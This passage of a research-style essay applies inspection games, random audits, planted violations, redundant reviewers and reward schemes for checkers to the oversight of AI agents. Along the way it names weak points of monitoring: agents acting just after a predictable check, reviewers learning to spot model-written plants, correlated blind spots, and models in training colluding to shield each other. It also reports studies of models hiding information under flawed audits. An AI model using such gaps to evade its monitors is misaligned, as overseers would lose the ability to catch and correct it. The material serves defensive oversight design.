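where s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m of the n periods. For three inspections in 30 days, this is 9.6% on the first day, slightly less than the 10% of an even spread. The inspector can use the formula without knowing how many violations the other party intends, or whether one has already succeeded unseen, which is the normal position of someone overseeing an AI system.

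In other circumstances, a fixed schedule is better. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator and a firm that stays compliant or non-compliant for some time. The firm's effort makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it, and the regulator can learn the firm's state only through a costly inspection. If the regulator cannot commit to a checking rate, its best policy is to inspect at regular, predictable intervals. When an inspection is due and nobody comes, the firm knows that the regulator has become lax and stops making an effort, so the regulator has a strong reason to turn up. With random inspections, the firm could never be sure that the regulator had skipped one.

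If the regulator can commit, random inspections achieve the same result at a lower expected cost. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that an institution can get closer to commitment by separating the people who plan inspections from those who carry them out, and by keeping public records that outsiders can verify. They also describe work by Varas and colleagues in which random inspections give the strongest incentives, but inspections at fixed times can still be best when the public needs the information they produce.

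Inspections on fixed dates work when problems last long enough to be found. An inspector who arrives on a known date can still find a badly maintained aircraft, because nobody can repair years of neglect overnight. Fixed dates therefore suit things that change slowly, such as whether the monitoring software is running, what permissions agents have, or how a model scores on a standard set of tests. Random checks suit individual actions better, because an AI agent's harmful action may be over in a second, and an agent that knew the schedule could act just after a check.

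### Random audits of taxpayers and mayors

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment with random tax audits on a stratified, representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

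The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but made no difference to the income that third parties also reported. The study thus used one sample both to measure evasion and to test deterrence. Its results also suggest that checks of AI agents would achieve more on work recorded only in the agent's own account than on work that an independent log already covers.

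Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has selected municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to examine how the municipality spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) reports 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. The average chance of selection was only 1.3% per lottery, but repeated lotteries raised the chance over a mayor's four-year term to between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state.

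Avis and colleagues compared municipalities being audited for the first time with municipalities that the lottery had picked before. The two groups differed only by chance, and both faced the same risk of a future audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities audited before. In places with local media, an additional audit of a neighbouring municipality lowered corruption by 7.5%. Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors did not know the real risk and revised their estimates when they saw an audit. They attribute 72% of the reduction to fear of legal consequences, and a past audit raised the chance of legal action by 20%.

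The 8% understates the whole programme's effect, because the comparison group also faced the threat of an audit. Avis and colleagues tested whether audited mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, which could make the 8% an overestimate, and found no evidence that they had.

They also summarise experiments that changed the risk of an audit directly. In Indonesia, Olken found that 24% of the reported spending on village projects was missing, and that making an audit certain reduced this by 8 percentage points. In Brazil, the government told 120 municipalities a year in advance that it would audit 30 of them. Zamboni and Litschig found that this raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, where officials could anticipate the audits, audit reports published just before an election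 reduced corruption for a while, but the effect had faded by later rounds.

The Brazilian audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored food. Fear of an audit can lead an official to stop stealing, but it does not make a disorganised office competent. Similarly, checks cannot deter fixed-rate faults in an AI system.

### Whether audits deter AI systems

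The mayors responded because they remembered audits, heard about others on the radio and had careers to lose. An AI system may have none of these reasons to respond. Penalties in training can still change its behaviour, as the inspection game assumed, but they work differently from a mayor's fear of prosecution, so the size of the effect in Brazil or Denmark can't be used to estimate the effect of training penalties.

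Direct tests on language models have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues had five commercial models choose among reports ranging from fully honest to all zeros, which hid everything. When a table showed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always hid everything under the flawed audit rule and reported honestly under the sound one. They adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule and had to work out the best choice themselves. Picking the highest number from a table is a weak test of whether audits would deter a model during real work, but the experiment shows that announcing an audit policy may have little effect on a model that doesn't work out what the policy implies.

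In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one copy of GPT-4.1 act as a trader and another as a risk manager. The trader proposed deals along with a few checkable claims, such as that the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited a share of the proposals. The rate of bad approvals, meaning approved deals that broke the rules, stayed below 1% at every audit rate from zero to 100%. In a separate test at a 30% audit rate, the researchers varied the number of claims examined in each audit.

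| Claims examined per audit | Bad approvals |
|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.6% |
| 2 of 4 | 1.2% |
| 4 of 4 | 1.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as deterrence, with the prospect of a small random check keeping all the claims honest. The results don't support that reading well, because bad approvals were just as rare when there were no audits. In another test, the trader gained 2 from a successful deception and lost 1 from a detected one. By the paper's formula, deception then has a positive expected payoff unless the chance of detection is at least two in three. With a 30% audit rate, that chance was at most 30%, yet bad approvals stayed at 0.4%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 was not inclined to cheat in this setting, so there was almost no cheating for the audits to deter.

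The agents in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town did misbehave. All of them were built on Grok, whose agents had been the most violent in an earlier version of the simulation. In one study, victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. Some runs relied on witnesses, who could prove 42% of reports, while others kept a signed record of every action, which proved 92%. The runs with the record had 118 crimes in total, compared with 154 in the runs without it, and had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs.

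The sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, typically within one hour of simulated time. Most of the other eight sanctions came just before the run ended. In an earlier study, agents committed 267 and 260 crimes in the two versions with sanctions, and 191 in the version without. Some of the crimes were retaliation against agents that had reported a crime.

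Most of this comes from one agent, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", so it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Among the other agents, crimes in the earlier study fell from 39 without sanctions to 18 with witnesses and 9 with the signed record. This would fit a deterrent effect, but it could also be chance, since runs with identical rules differed greatly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system, so they had an interest in the result, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

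The agent was not trained between a sanction and its next decision, so the sanction changed its situation in the game and the text it read, but not the model itself. The experiment therefore suggests that punishing a deployed agent may do little when its instructions encourage the punished behavior. It did not test whether penalties in training would have worked. An overseer who cannot retrain a system should not count on sampling its actions to deter misbehavior, and should instead choose the sample to measure or stop it.

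## Planting violations to keep monitors checking

A sampling plan determines which actions a monitor examines, but not how carefully. If nearly all the actions are harmless, a monitor can approve every one without reading it and rarely be wrong. An overseer can change this by mixing harmless *planted violations* in with the real actions. The overseer knows which actions are planted and can check whether the monitor caught them.

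Planting violations gives the monitor a reason to check and lets the overseer estimate d, the probability that the monitor detects a violation. If the monitor finds 80 of 100 planted violations, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 71% to 87%, assuming real violations are as easy to find as planted ones. The overseer needs this estimate to interpret a clean record.

### How many violations to plant

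Let h be the share of examined items that are planted, and F the monitor's penalty for missing one. Suppose the monitor cares only about its own costs and pays nothing for missing a real violation, because nobody finds out. Approving an item unread then costs it hF on average. Checking the item costs c and still leaves a chance of h(1 − d) of missing a plant, for a total of c + h(1 − d)F. Checking is at least as good when

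h ≥ c/(dF).

If a check costs 2, detects 80% of violations, and F is 200, the overseer has to plant violations in 1.25% of items, or one in 80. This is the break-even rule with h in place of q and F in place of L. But the overseer can choose h and F, so the monitor still has a reason to check however well the AI system behaves.

At this rate, the overseer needs about 127 plants for 10,000 real actions, which adds only 1.3% to the monitor's work. A smaller penalty requires a higher rate, which rises to 12.5% when F is 20.

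A monitor could also avoid the penalty for missed plants by rejecting everything. At a planting rate of 1.25%, a monitor that checks loses 2.5 per item on average, including penalties for the plants it misses. Checking is therefore the better choice if the monitor loses slightly more than 2.5 for each harmless action it rejects.

Stopping the monitor from checking superficially is harder. Suppose a glance costs 0.2 and finds half of the plants. Glancing then costs the monitor an average of 1.45 per item, compared with 2.5 for a full check, so it will only glance. A full check costs 1.8 more than a glance and finds another 30% of the plants, which is worthwhile only if the planting rate h is at least 1.8/(0.3 × 200) = 3%. If a glance found 80% of the plants, as many as a full check finds, a full check would not be worthwhile at any planting rate.

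The overseer also has to keep planting, so the planting rate needs the same kind of commitment as a checking rate.

### Forced errors in Truebit

Teutsch and Reitwießner built their system, Truebit, around planted errors. A customer posts a computing task, a solver does it for a fee, and verifiers look for mistakes. To give verifiers something to find, Truebit forces solvers to submit a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000:

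1. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes a *hash* of each. A hash is a short code that commits the solver to an answer without revealing it.
2. A random number determines which answer the solver has to present. It comes partly from the next block on the blockchain and partly from a secret that the solver fixed in advance.
3. Verifiers see only the hash of the presented answer, so they have to do the calculation themselves to find out whether it is wrong.
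4. A verifier who challenges a forced error wins a jackpot. The solver then reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets it.

The solver learns whether an error is due only after committing to both answers, and so cannot volunteer just for the tasks with jackpots.

The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing. If a check costs 2 and always detects an error, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of at least 2,000. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax that Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost. With the tax, a calculation that costs 10 would cost the customer between 60 and 510.

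Such large prizes attract people who want to win them without checking, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel". Someone with many accounts could claim most of a shared jackpot, so Truebit halves the total payout with each additional challenge. But then an attacker who finds a forced error can reduce the jackpot to almost nothing by challenging it a hundred times. Honest verifiers may then give up, leaving nobody to check the false answer that the attacker submits next. The proposed defence is for verifiers to keep choosing tasks at random whatever happens. With an average of five verifiers per task, any given task would have a more than 99% chance of being checked.

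### Attention challenges and hidden flags

An *optimistic rollup* posts the results of many transactions to a blockchain without a proof, and the results stand unless someone shows an error within a set period. Edward Felten, who co-designed the rollup Arbitrum, proposed *attention challenges* to keep its verifiers working. A verifier occasionally has to respond by posting its own result, and it must calculate that result to find out whether a response is due. A verifier that skips the work will eventually miss a response and pay a penalty. Unlike Truebit, this design needs no false answers. If a response is due for one result in 100 and each calculation costs 2, a penalty of 200 is enough.

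*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) analyzes a related test. After a small share of results, the rollup's smart contract picks one verifier at random. That verifier has a limited time to send two hashes that combine to give the posted result. It should know both hashes if it has processed the transactions. In Lee's analysis, testing fewer than 1% of results with fines under $1,000 can make checking the best choice. But because the contract announces its pick, a verifier could wait until it is picked to process the transactions, so the time limit has to be too short for that. Felten's version avoids this problem because an idle verifier never learns that a response is due.

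The "capture-the-flag" design by Zhao and colleagues hides planted flags inside honest work. Each stage of the prover's training has a normal *seed*, a number that fixes the stage's random choices. In some stages, the prover instead uses one of two alternative seeds, which marks the stage as a flag of type 1 or type 2. A verifier repeats the stage with the normal seed and, if the result differs, tries an alternative seed to identify the flag. It earns a reward for each flag it identifies and loses twice as much for a wrong report. The design uses two types because, with only one, a verifier could report a flag whenever the normal seed gave a different result, without finding out whether the prover had cheated.

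This gets around the theorem that no payment can make everyone honest when verifiers report only "success" or "fail". If 20% of stages contain flags and a check costs 2, the reward must be at least 22 per flag. If the other verifiers are honest, a verifier who checks honestly then earns 2.2 per stage on average after costs, while one who reports every stage as normal loses 8.8.

Zhao and colleagues considered planting entire fake training runs but decided against it. If nearly every stage of a fake is wrong, a verifier can recognise it after checking one stage and stop, much like the monitor that only glances. If only a few stages are wrong, producing the fake takes nearly all of the training work, whereas a flagged stage is still useful training.

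A more general argument for planting comes from *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024), which studies blockchains on which a group votes on each block. Some members are always honest, some maximise their own payoff, and some behave arbitrarily. Fines for visible rule-breaking make honest checking stable against small changes in the number of selfish or faulty members. Adding planted errors makes it stable for any numbers of such members below certain thresholds. A plausible reason is that a fine for approving an invalid block matters only if invalid blocks occur, and planting ensures that they do.

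The evidence for these designs is almost entirely mathematical. Lee wrote in June 2025 that existing optimistic rollups had no way to test whether verifiers were paying attention, and that concrete designs had been "notably absent". Zhao and colleagues tested their system by training two small image-recognition models on one computer. They measured how often cheating provers succeeded and how much computation the checks took, but not whether paid verifiers did their job.

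### Whether planting restores human attention

The planting condition assumes that a monitor with a reason to check will find any violations present. People miss rare targets even when they try to find them, so planting has to make them better at searching as well as give them a reason to check.

Airports have the most experience with planting violations. Many countries require *threat image projection*, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take remedial training. Earlier research found that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more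 engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and outsiders cannot measure the benefit because the performance data are classified.

In the laboratory, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Peltier and Becker report that only one worked: interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Participants also searched ten bursts of 40 images, spread among the 1,000. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. With these bursts, they missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones.

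They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, one of people who screen cell samples for cervical cancer and one of baggage screeners, found that bursts did improve sensitivity. The effect fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to continue. They added 40% to the work in Wolfe's experiment.

False feedback might achieve the same effect with less effort, since it needs no planted violations. Kunar and colleagues repeatedly told participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, when most people missed 20%. These participants missed fewer cancers than a control group but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. In a second experiment, participants also heard that they were raising too many false alarms. They still raised more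 than the control group, and they did not reliably miss fewer cancers.

Becker and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with *probe trials*, which are planted targets scattered through the search. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. One method scattered 50 extra displays among these, all containing a T. Another added 50 displays in a burst, but only half of them contained a T. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

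In the later experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment with 32 students and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another with 81. Probes helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common.

The improvement depended on what the probes contained. When every probe contained the same letter, students became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the letter they saw most often in the probes, but did not look at more items, which may explain this. Similarly, Wolfe and colleagues had found that putting a water bottle in 44% of luggage images did not help people find a gun in 1% of them.

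Becker and colleagues think probes increased sensitivity, but there were too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity or to rule out that students had only become more willing to report targets. The eye tracking is better evidence of a real improvement, because the share of targets that students missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

Chen and Howe asked whether planting targets was a better use of people's time than adding a second reviewer. In their double-screening condition, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other condition, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target. These raised the apparent prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials, as radiologists would need to.

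When the targets were fuzzy discs that simulated tumours, catch trials probably increased detections, but they also nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Sensitivity was no better than with double screening. There was weak evidence of an improvement when the targets were letters, which were easier to tell from the background. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

Each experiment had only 14 initial observers, all without medical training. The experiments also compared catch trials to a second reviewer, not to a single reviewer working without catch trials. Catch trials may therefore still help a single reviewer, but these results give no reason to prefer them to adding a second reviewer.

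### When more alarms are worth having

Making reviewers more willing to report violations can help even if their sensitivity stays the same, because people looking for rare targets often demand too much evidence. The next table again uses the ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, who weighs misses and false alarms equally. Of 10,000 real actions, 100 are violations. Plants make violations seem more common, so the reviewer lowers the threshold for reporting to match. The last column assumes that the overseer's actual loss is 1,000 for each miss and 50 for each false alarm, and excludes any loss from using plants.

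| Apparent prevalence | Real violations caught | False alarms | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no plants) | 10 | 5 | 90,250 |
| 2.2% (planting rate of 1.25%) | 19 | 19 | 81,950 |
| 10% | 46 | 177 | 62,850 |
| 50% | 84 | 1,570 | 94,500 |

Planting some violations helps a great deal, but planting enough to raise the apparent prevalence to 50% is worse than planting none. The cost is lowest, at about 60,000, when the apparent prevalence is about 17%. That takes about 1,900 planted violations for 10,000 real actions, compared with the 127 that are enough to make checking worthwhile for the monitor.

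A planting rate that keeps a rational program checking may therefore do little to keep a person attentive. In the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, Becker and colleagues, and Chen and Howe, planted targets made up between 8% and 42% of the items people saw. None of these experiments tested a rate near 1%.

### Planting in AI oversight

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers planted one dangerous command in each session to measure detection. Because each person got only one, the experiment could not show whether regular planting would have kept the testers alert. The study of programmers who received code with silent defects comes closer to showing this, since they fixed more of the defects after seeing how their first solutions had done. Both were one-off tests, not a routine part of oversight.

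Routine planting would need convincing fake violations. A long transcript is harder to fake than a permission prompt, because the violation has to fit everything before and after it. If a language model writes the planted violations, reviewers may learn to recognise its style.

If reviewers can recognise plants, the overseer will overestimate how well they catch real violations. Suppose reviewers find 95% of plants but only 15% of real violations. After 3,000 checks that find no real violation, an overseer who assumes the 95% rate applies to both would conclude that the violation rate is below about 0.11%, when the limit should be about 0.67%. Introducing a new style of plant from time to time can reveal the problem, because detection should fall if reviewers have been relying on the old style.

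Planted violations also have to resemble the violations that matter, and an overseer can plant only the kinds it has thought of. Reviewers who regularly find planted commands that delete files may look for those first and become no better at noticing a false homicide tip. Varying the planted violations might help, since people can search for a broad category such as "weapons", but Becker and colleagues say this needs further research.

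Planted violations can also outnumber real ones in the reports. With 127 plants among 10,000 actions, a real violation rate of 0.1% and a d of 80%, reviewers would find about 102 plants and 8 real violations. If all 110 reports went to an incident team, the team would spend most of its time on drills and might dismiss a real violation as another drill. Airports avoid this by immediately telling the screener that the threat was planted. An overseer of AI systems could do the same and remove the plant before the report reaches the incident team.

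An overseer who plants violations should fix a reliable list of them before the review starts. Otherwise someone could excuse a real violation by calling it a plant. Truebit has the same problem and solves it by making the solver prove that an error was forced. The list also helps developers keep plants out of training data, where a later model might learn to imitate them.

Reviewers may resent planting if it feels like a trap. A careful reviewer who detects 80% of violations would still miss about 25 of the 127 plants and lose 5,000 in penalties. The overseer can raise their basic pay to compensate, or use the results for training instead of fines, though this weakens the incentive to check. Unlike false feedback, which works only while people believe it, the planting policy doesn't need to be secret, because reviewers must expect plants to have a reason to check.

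If an automated monitor no longer learns, planted violations can measure how well it detects them but cannot motivate it to keep checking. Apollo Research used simulated attacks to measure detection by Anthropic's classifier. The classifier missed fewer of these attacks after Anthropic used some of the results to improve it, but part of that gain may be specific to those attacks.

Planting violations could also keep a monitor checking during training. In the earlier example of a solver and an auditor, auditing no longer raised the auditor's expected reward once more than 82% of answers were good. If the solver became almost perfect, the developer would have to plant bad answers in about 18% of cases to keep the auditor challenging every answer. The auditor would then learn mostly from planted answers, and training would reward it for recognising them whether or not it could recognise a real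 violation.

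## Second reviewers, rewards and audits of the checkers

An overseer who adds reviewers may end up with less checking than one reviewer would do, because each bears only part of the loss from a missed violation.

Suppose one action in 100 is a violation, an undetected violation costs $1,000, and a check costs $3 and detects 80% of violations. A check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8, so it is worth making. But if four reviewers share any loss equally, a reviewer who pays $3 for a check saves only $2 of their own money. Nobody checks, which economists call *free-riding*, and the group loses an average of $10 per action.

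With two reviewers, each is willing to check an action only if the other doesn't, in which case checking saves that reviewer 4. A second check finds only a fifth as much as the first, so it saves 1.6 in total, or 0.8 for each reviewer. If the two can't agree on who checks what, they reach a mixed equilibrium in which each checks 31% of the time and 47% of actions go unchecked. Making one named person responsible for each action avoids this.

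If the two reviewers miss violations independently, a second check saves qd(1 − d)L, so it is worth paying for only when the violation rate q exceeds c/(d(1 − d)L). With the same figures, that break-even rate is 1.9%, five times the rate for the first check, so rare violations weaken the case for a second reviewer even more than the case for the first.

### What two people find

If one person detects 70% of faults, two people working independently should detect 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this calculation and warns that people who know about each other are rarely independent. They may make less effort in a team than alone, which is called *social loafing*.

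In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only a team score made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' finds combined, these teams did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback afterwards worked about as hard as people working alone, and their teams did find more failures.

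In that experiment, the partners monitored the system at the same time. Cymek studied people who inspect the same material one after the other, as two radiologists do with a mammogram. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. They could see an area clearly only by moving the mouse over it, which let Cymek record how much they inspected and for how long. One image in ten contained an E.

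In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector didn't see the first one's results. In the next, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but were actually scripted. The marks were all correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
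|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results hidden: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Marks visible: targets found after the marks stopped | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

When the results were hidden, nobody loafed, and pairs found slightly more than expected of two people working independently. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but they did not do significantly worse than people working alone, and the pairs still found far more than one person did.

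This is more encouraging than the earlier result, but with about 20 people per group, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences. In a previous study by Cymek, where inspectors also had other tasks, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results cut their effort considerably. Someone overseeing an AI agent alongside other work is closer to that situation. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer and scoring each reviewer separately would be sensible precautions, and neither would take much effort.

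In AI oversight, a person often reviews work after an automated monitor has checked it, rather than after another person has. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects on circuit boards. Half saw marks from a robot arm that they believed had inspected the boards first. The robot found 94.8% of the defects but missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

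The students with the robot looked at almost all of every board and took their time, so a record of their activity would not have revealed the problem. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students looked less attentively. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use "algorithmic loafing" for a similar habit of following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through.

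The human check still helped. On these figures, the robot and a loafing student together would miss about 1.8% of defects, compared with 5.2% for the robot alone. If the student stayed as attentive as those working alone, they would miss 0.8%. Five defects is a small sample. Cymek also told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that the main limitation was the laboratory setting, where people know that someone is watching them. Loafing could be worse over a long shift of routine work.

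### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Two reviewers can both work hard and still miss the same violations. If each misses 20% and their misses are independent, both miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of r, both miss

0.04 + 0.16r.

At a correlation of 0.5, that is 12%, three times as many. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this reasoning to defend imperfect AI monitors. A person who notices 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that notices 70% would together miss only 6%, so an AI that fails a safety benchmark by itself could still make a laboratory safer. If the person is tired and notices only half, they would miss 15%. Radpour argues that an AI's mistakes should be largely independent of human ones, because it doesn't get tired or used to bad practice. The figures are hypothetical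 and assume this independence, and Radpour acknowledges that the greatest danger is that people defer to an AI that is wrong.

The errors of Anthropic's testers and its classifier were correlated. The testers rejected six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but would have rejected about 16 if the errors had been independent. The testers and classifier worked separately and could not have relied on each other, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

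A second AI model may be a worse reviewer than a person if it learned from data similar to the first model's. Neural networks that do the same task can make correlated errors even when developers keep their training data and designs separate. Physical backups can also fail together. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped when it flew through volcanic ash. The industry had considered this practically impossible because it assumed the engines would fail independently.

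An overseer can test whether two reviewers tend to miss the same violations by giving both the same planted violations and counting how many both miss. Reviewers who work from different evidence, for example the agent's commands and the server's records, should share fewer misses than two who read the same transcript.

### Paying reviewers for what they find

A bonus for each violation found gives a reviewer a personal reason to check. Becker and Stigler made the classic case for paying enforcers this way in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), because they were concerned that enforcers might take bribes or neglect their work. According to *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), they preferred an approach that "rewards success" to one that penalises signs of weak enforcement.

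An offender who faces a penalty of 90 would pay an enforcer up to 90 to keep quiet. An enforcer on a fixed salary gains from any bribe, but one who earns 90 for reporting the offence would lose by accepting less, and the offender has no reason to offer more. Becker and Stigler also considered paying enforcers enough that they would not risk dismissal, and having them post a bond that they lose if caught cheating. An AI monitor takes no bribes, but two models in training could learn to protect each other, which is partly why Agarwal and colleagues set the rewards of their solver and auditor together.

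Checkers who are rewarded for finding misbehavior must also be penalized for false alarms, and the size of the penalty matters. In the model in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, a stronger penalty for wrongful arrest reduces the number of innocent people convicted but can increase crime, because officers become more reluctant to arrest anyone. But if officers initially had little accountability, a stronger penalty reduces both wrongful convictions and crime, because officers investigate more carefully.

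An inspector who earns money from violations may want some to continue. The economist Luciano Andreozzi showed that rewarding inspectors more can increase violations. His result depends on the inspector moving first, by choosing a checking rate to which potential violators then respond.

In a simplified example, the AI system from the inspection game complies if the overseer checks more than 12.5% of its actions. An inspector loses 2 for each check and 20 for each violation that gets through, and earns a reward for each violation caught.

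| Reward per catch | Violation rate if neither side moves first | Inspector's payoff per action, checking just over 12.5% | Inspector's payoff per action, checking just under 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1% | −0.25 | −8.25 |
| 200 | 1.1% | −0.25 | +1.75 |

If neither side moves first, doubling the inspector's reward for each catch almost halves the violation rate. An inspector who moves first and earns 100 per catch prefers to deter violations. At 200 per catch, the inspector does better by checking slightly less often, so that the system violates every time and the inspector collects the reward on one action in ten. The shift from deterring violations to allowing them would be more gradual with many potential violators who have different amounts to gain.

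The inspector may not need to announce a rate. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, shows that a forward-looking inspector who faces a population of short-sighted offenders gets the same payoff as one who can commit to a checking rate. This is good if the inspector wants fewer violations, but bad if the inspector profits from them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* reaches a related conclusion, that even an authority with unlimited funds for rewards cannot push crime below a certain level, because the monitor won't carry out the most intensive policies.

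Much of this danger disappears if the person who earns the bonus doesn't decide how much to check. An AI developer could pay reviewers for each violation they find while a program chooses the transcripts they read. Reviewers could still keep quiet about a flaw that brings them regular bonuses, so it would help to pay more for explaining a new kind of violation than for reporting another example of a known one.

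### Paying the auditors of AI companies

Governments face the same choice when they pay outside auditors to examine AI companies. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) model a market with 50 auditors and 50 companies, where each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tests. Before any government payment, a careful auditor that makes this investment loses 1 on each job but catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless auditor breaks even and catches no unsafe companies. The companies can tell which auditors are careful, but the government can't. Some companies behave safely only when they face a careful auditor.

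The researchers compare two ways to award auditors a payment of 1.2. A bounty goes only to an auditor who catches an unsafe company. Under what they call a "vigilant" incentive, every auditor receives the payment but has to return it if an unsafe company turns out to have escaped detection.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Vigilant: careful auditor | Vigilant: careless auditor |
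|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty fails against companies that adapt, because they behave when the auditor is careful. An auditor who invested in good tests then catches nobody and never collects the bounty, however large it is. The vigilant incentive instead pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour, which makes careful auditing worthwhile in the first row.

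The last row shows that the verifier's dilemma remains. Once companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a careless auditor keeps the whole payment and saves the expense of testing. In the simulations, auditors sometimes became complacent and unsafe companies returned, but the vigilant incentive usually sustained auditing under the conditions where society gains from safer behaviour.

A government can take the money back only if it finds out that an auditor missed something, and Bova and colleagues accept that this would require a strong capacity to monitor AI incidents. If unsafe behaviour is rare or causes no visible damage, careless auditors could keep their payments for years. The benefit was also weaker when the researchers reduced the number of AI companies to ten, and the market for the most advanced models is at least that concentrated. The incentive can slow companies down even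 where the risks are too low to justify the delay.

### Scoring reviewers against each other

All these payments require someone to discover the truth eventually. When nobody can, *peer prediction* rewards honest reports by paying each reviewer according to how their report compares with another reviewer's report on the same item.

Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with the flags that their capture-the-flag design hides in honest work. Several verifiers examine the same work and commit to their reports before seeing anyone else's. Everyone knows how common the flags are, but whoever pays the verifiers doesn't know where the flags are. A fixed table gives a score for each pair of reports, and each verifier earns the average of its scores against all the others.

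Suppose 20% of items contain a flag, a check costs 2 and always reveals the flag, and there are almost no real violations. Two verifiers each earn 4 if their reports agree and lose 26 if they disagree. If one verifier checks honestly, the other's payoffs are as follows.

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Check and report honestly | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Report "no flag" without checking | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 26 = −2 |
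| Report "flag" without checking | 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 26 = −20 |

Zhao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a payment table with which a verifier who expects the others to be honest makes money only by checking honestly, and loses money by guessing or lying. The guarantee still holds when there is a small, unknown rate of real cheating, and the table can also allow for verifiers who sometimes miss a flag.

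The flags are essential because, if only 0.1% of items differed from the rest, a verifier who always reported "nothing found" would agree with an honest one 99.9% of the time. The penalty for disagreement would have to be nearly 6,000 to make that strategy lose 2 per item, and a single honest mistake would cancel the earnings from thousands of careful checks.

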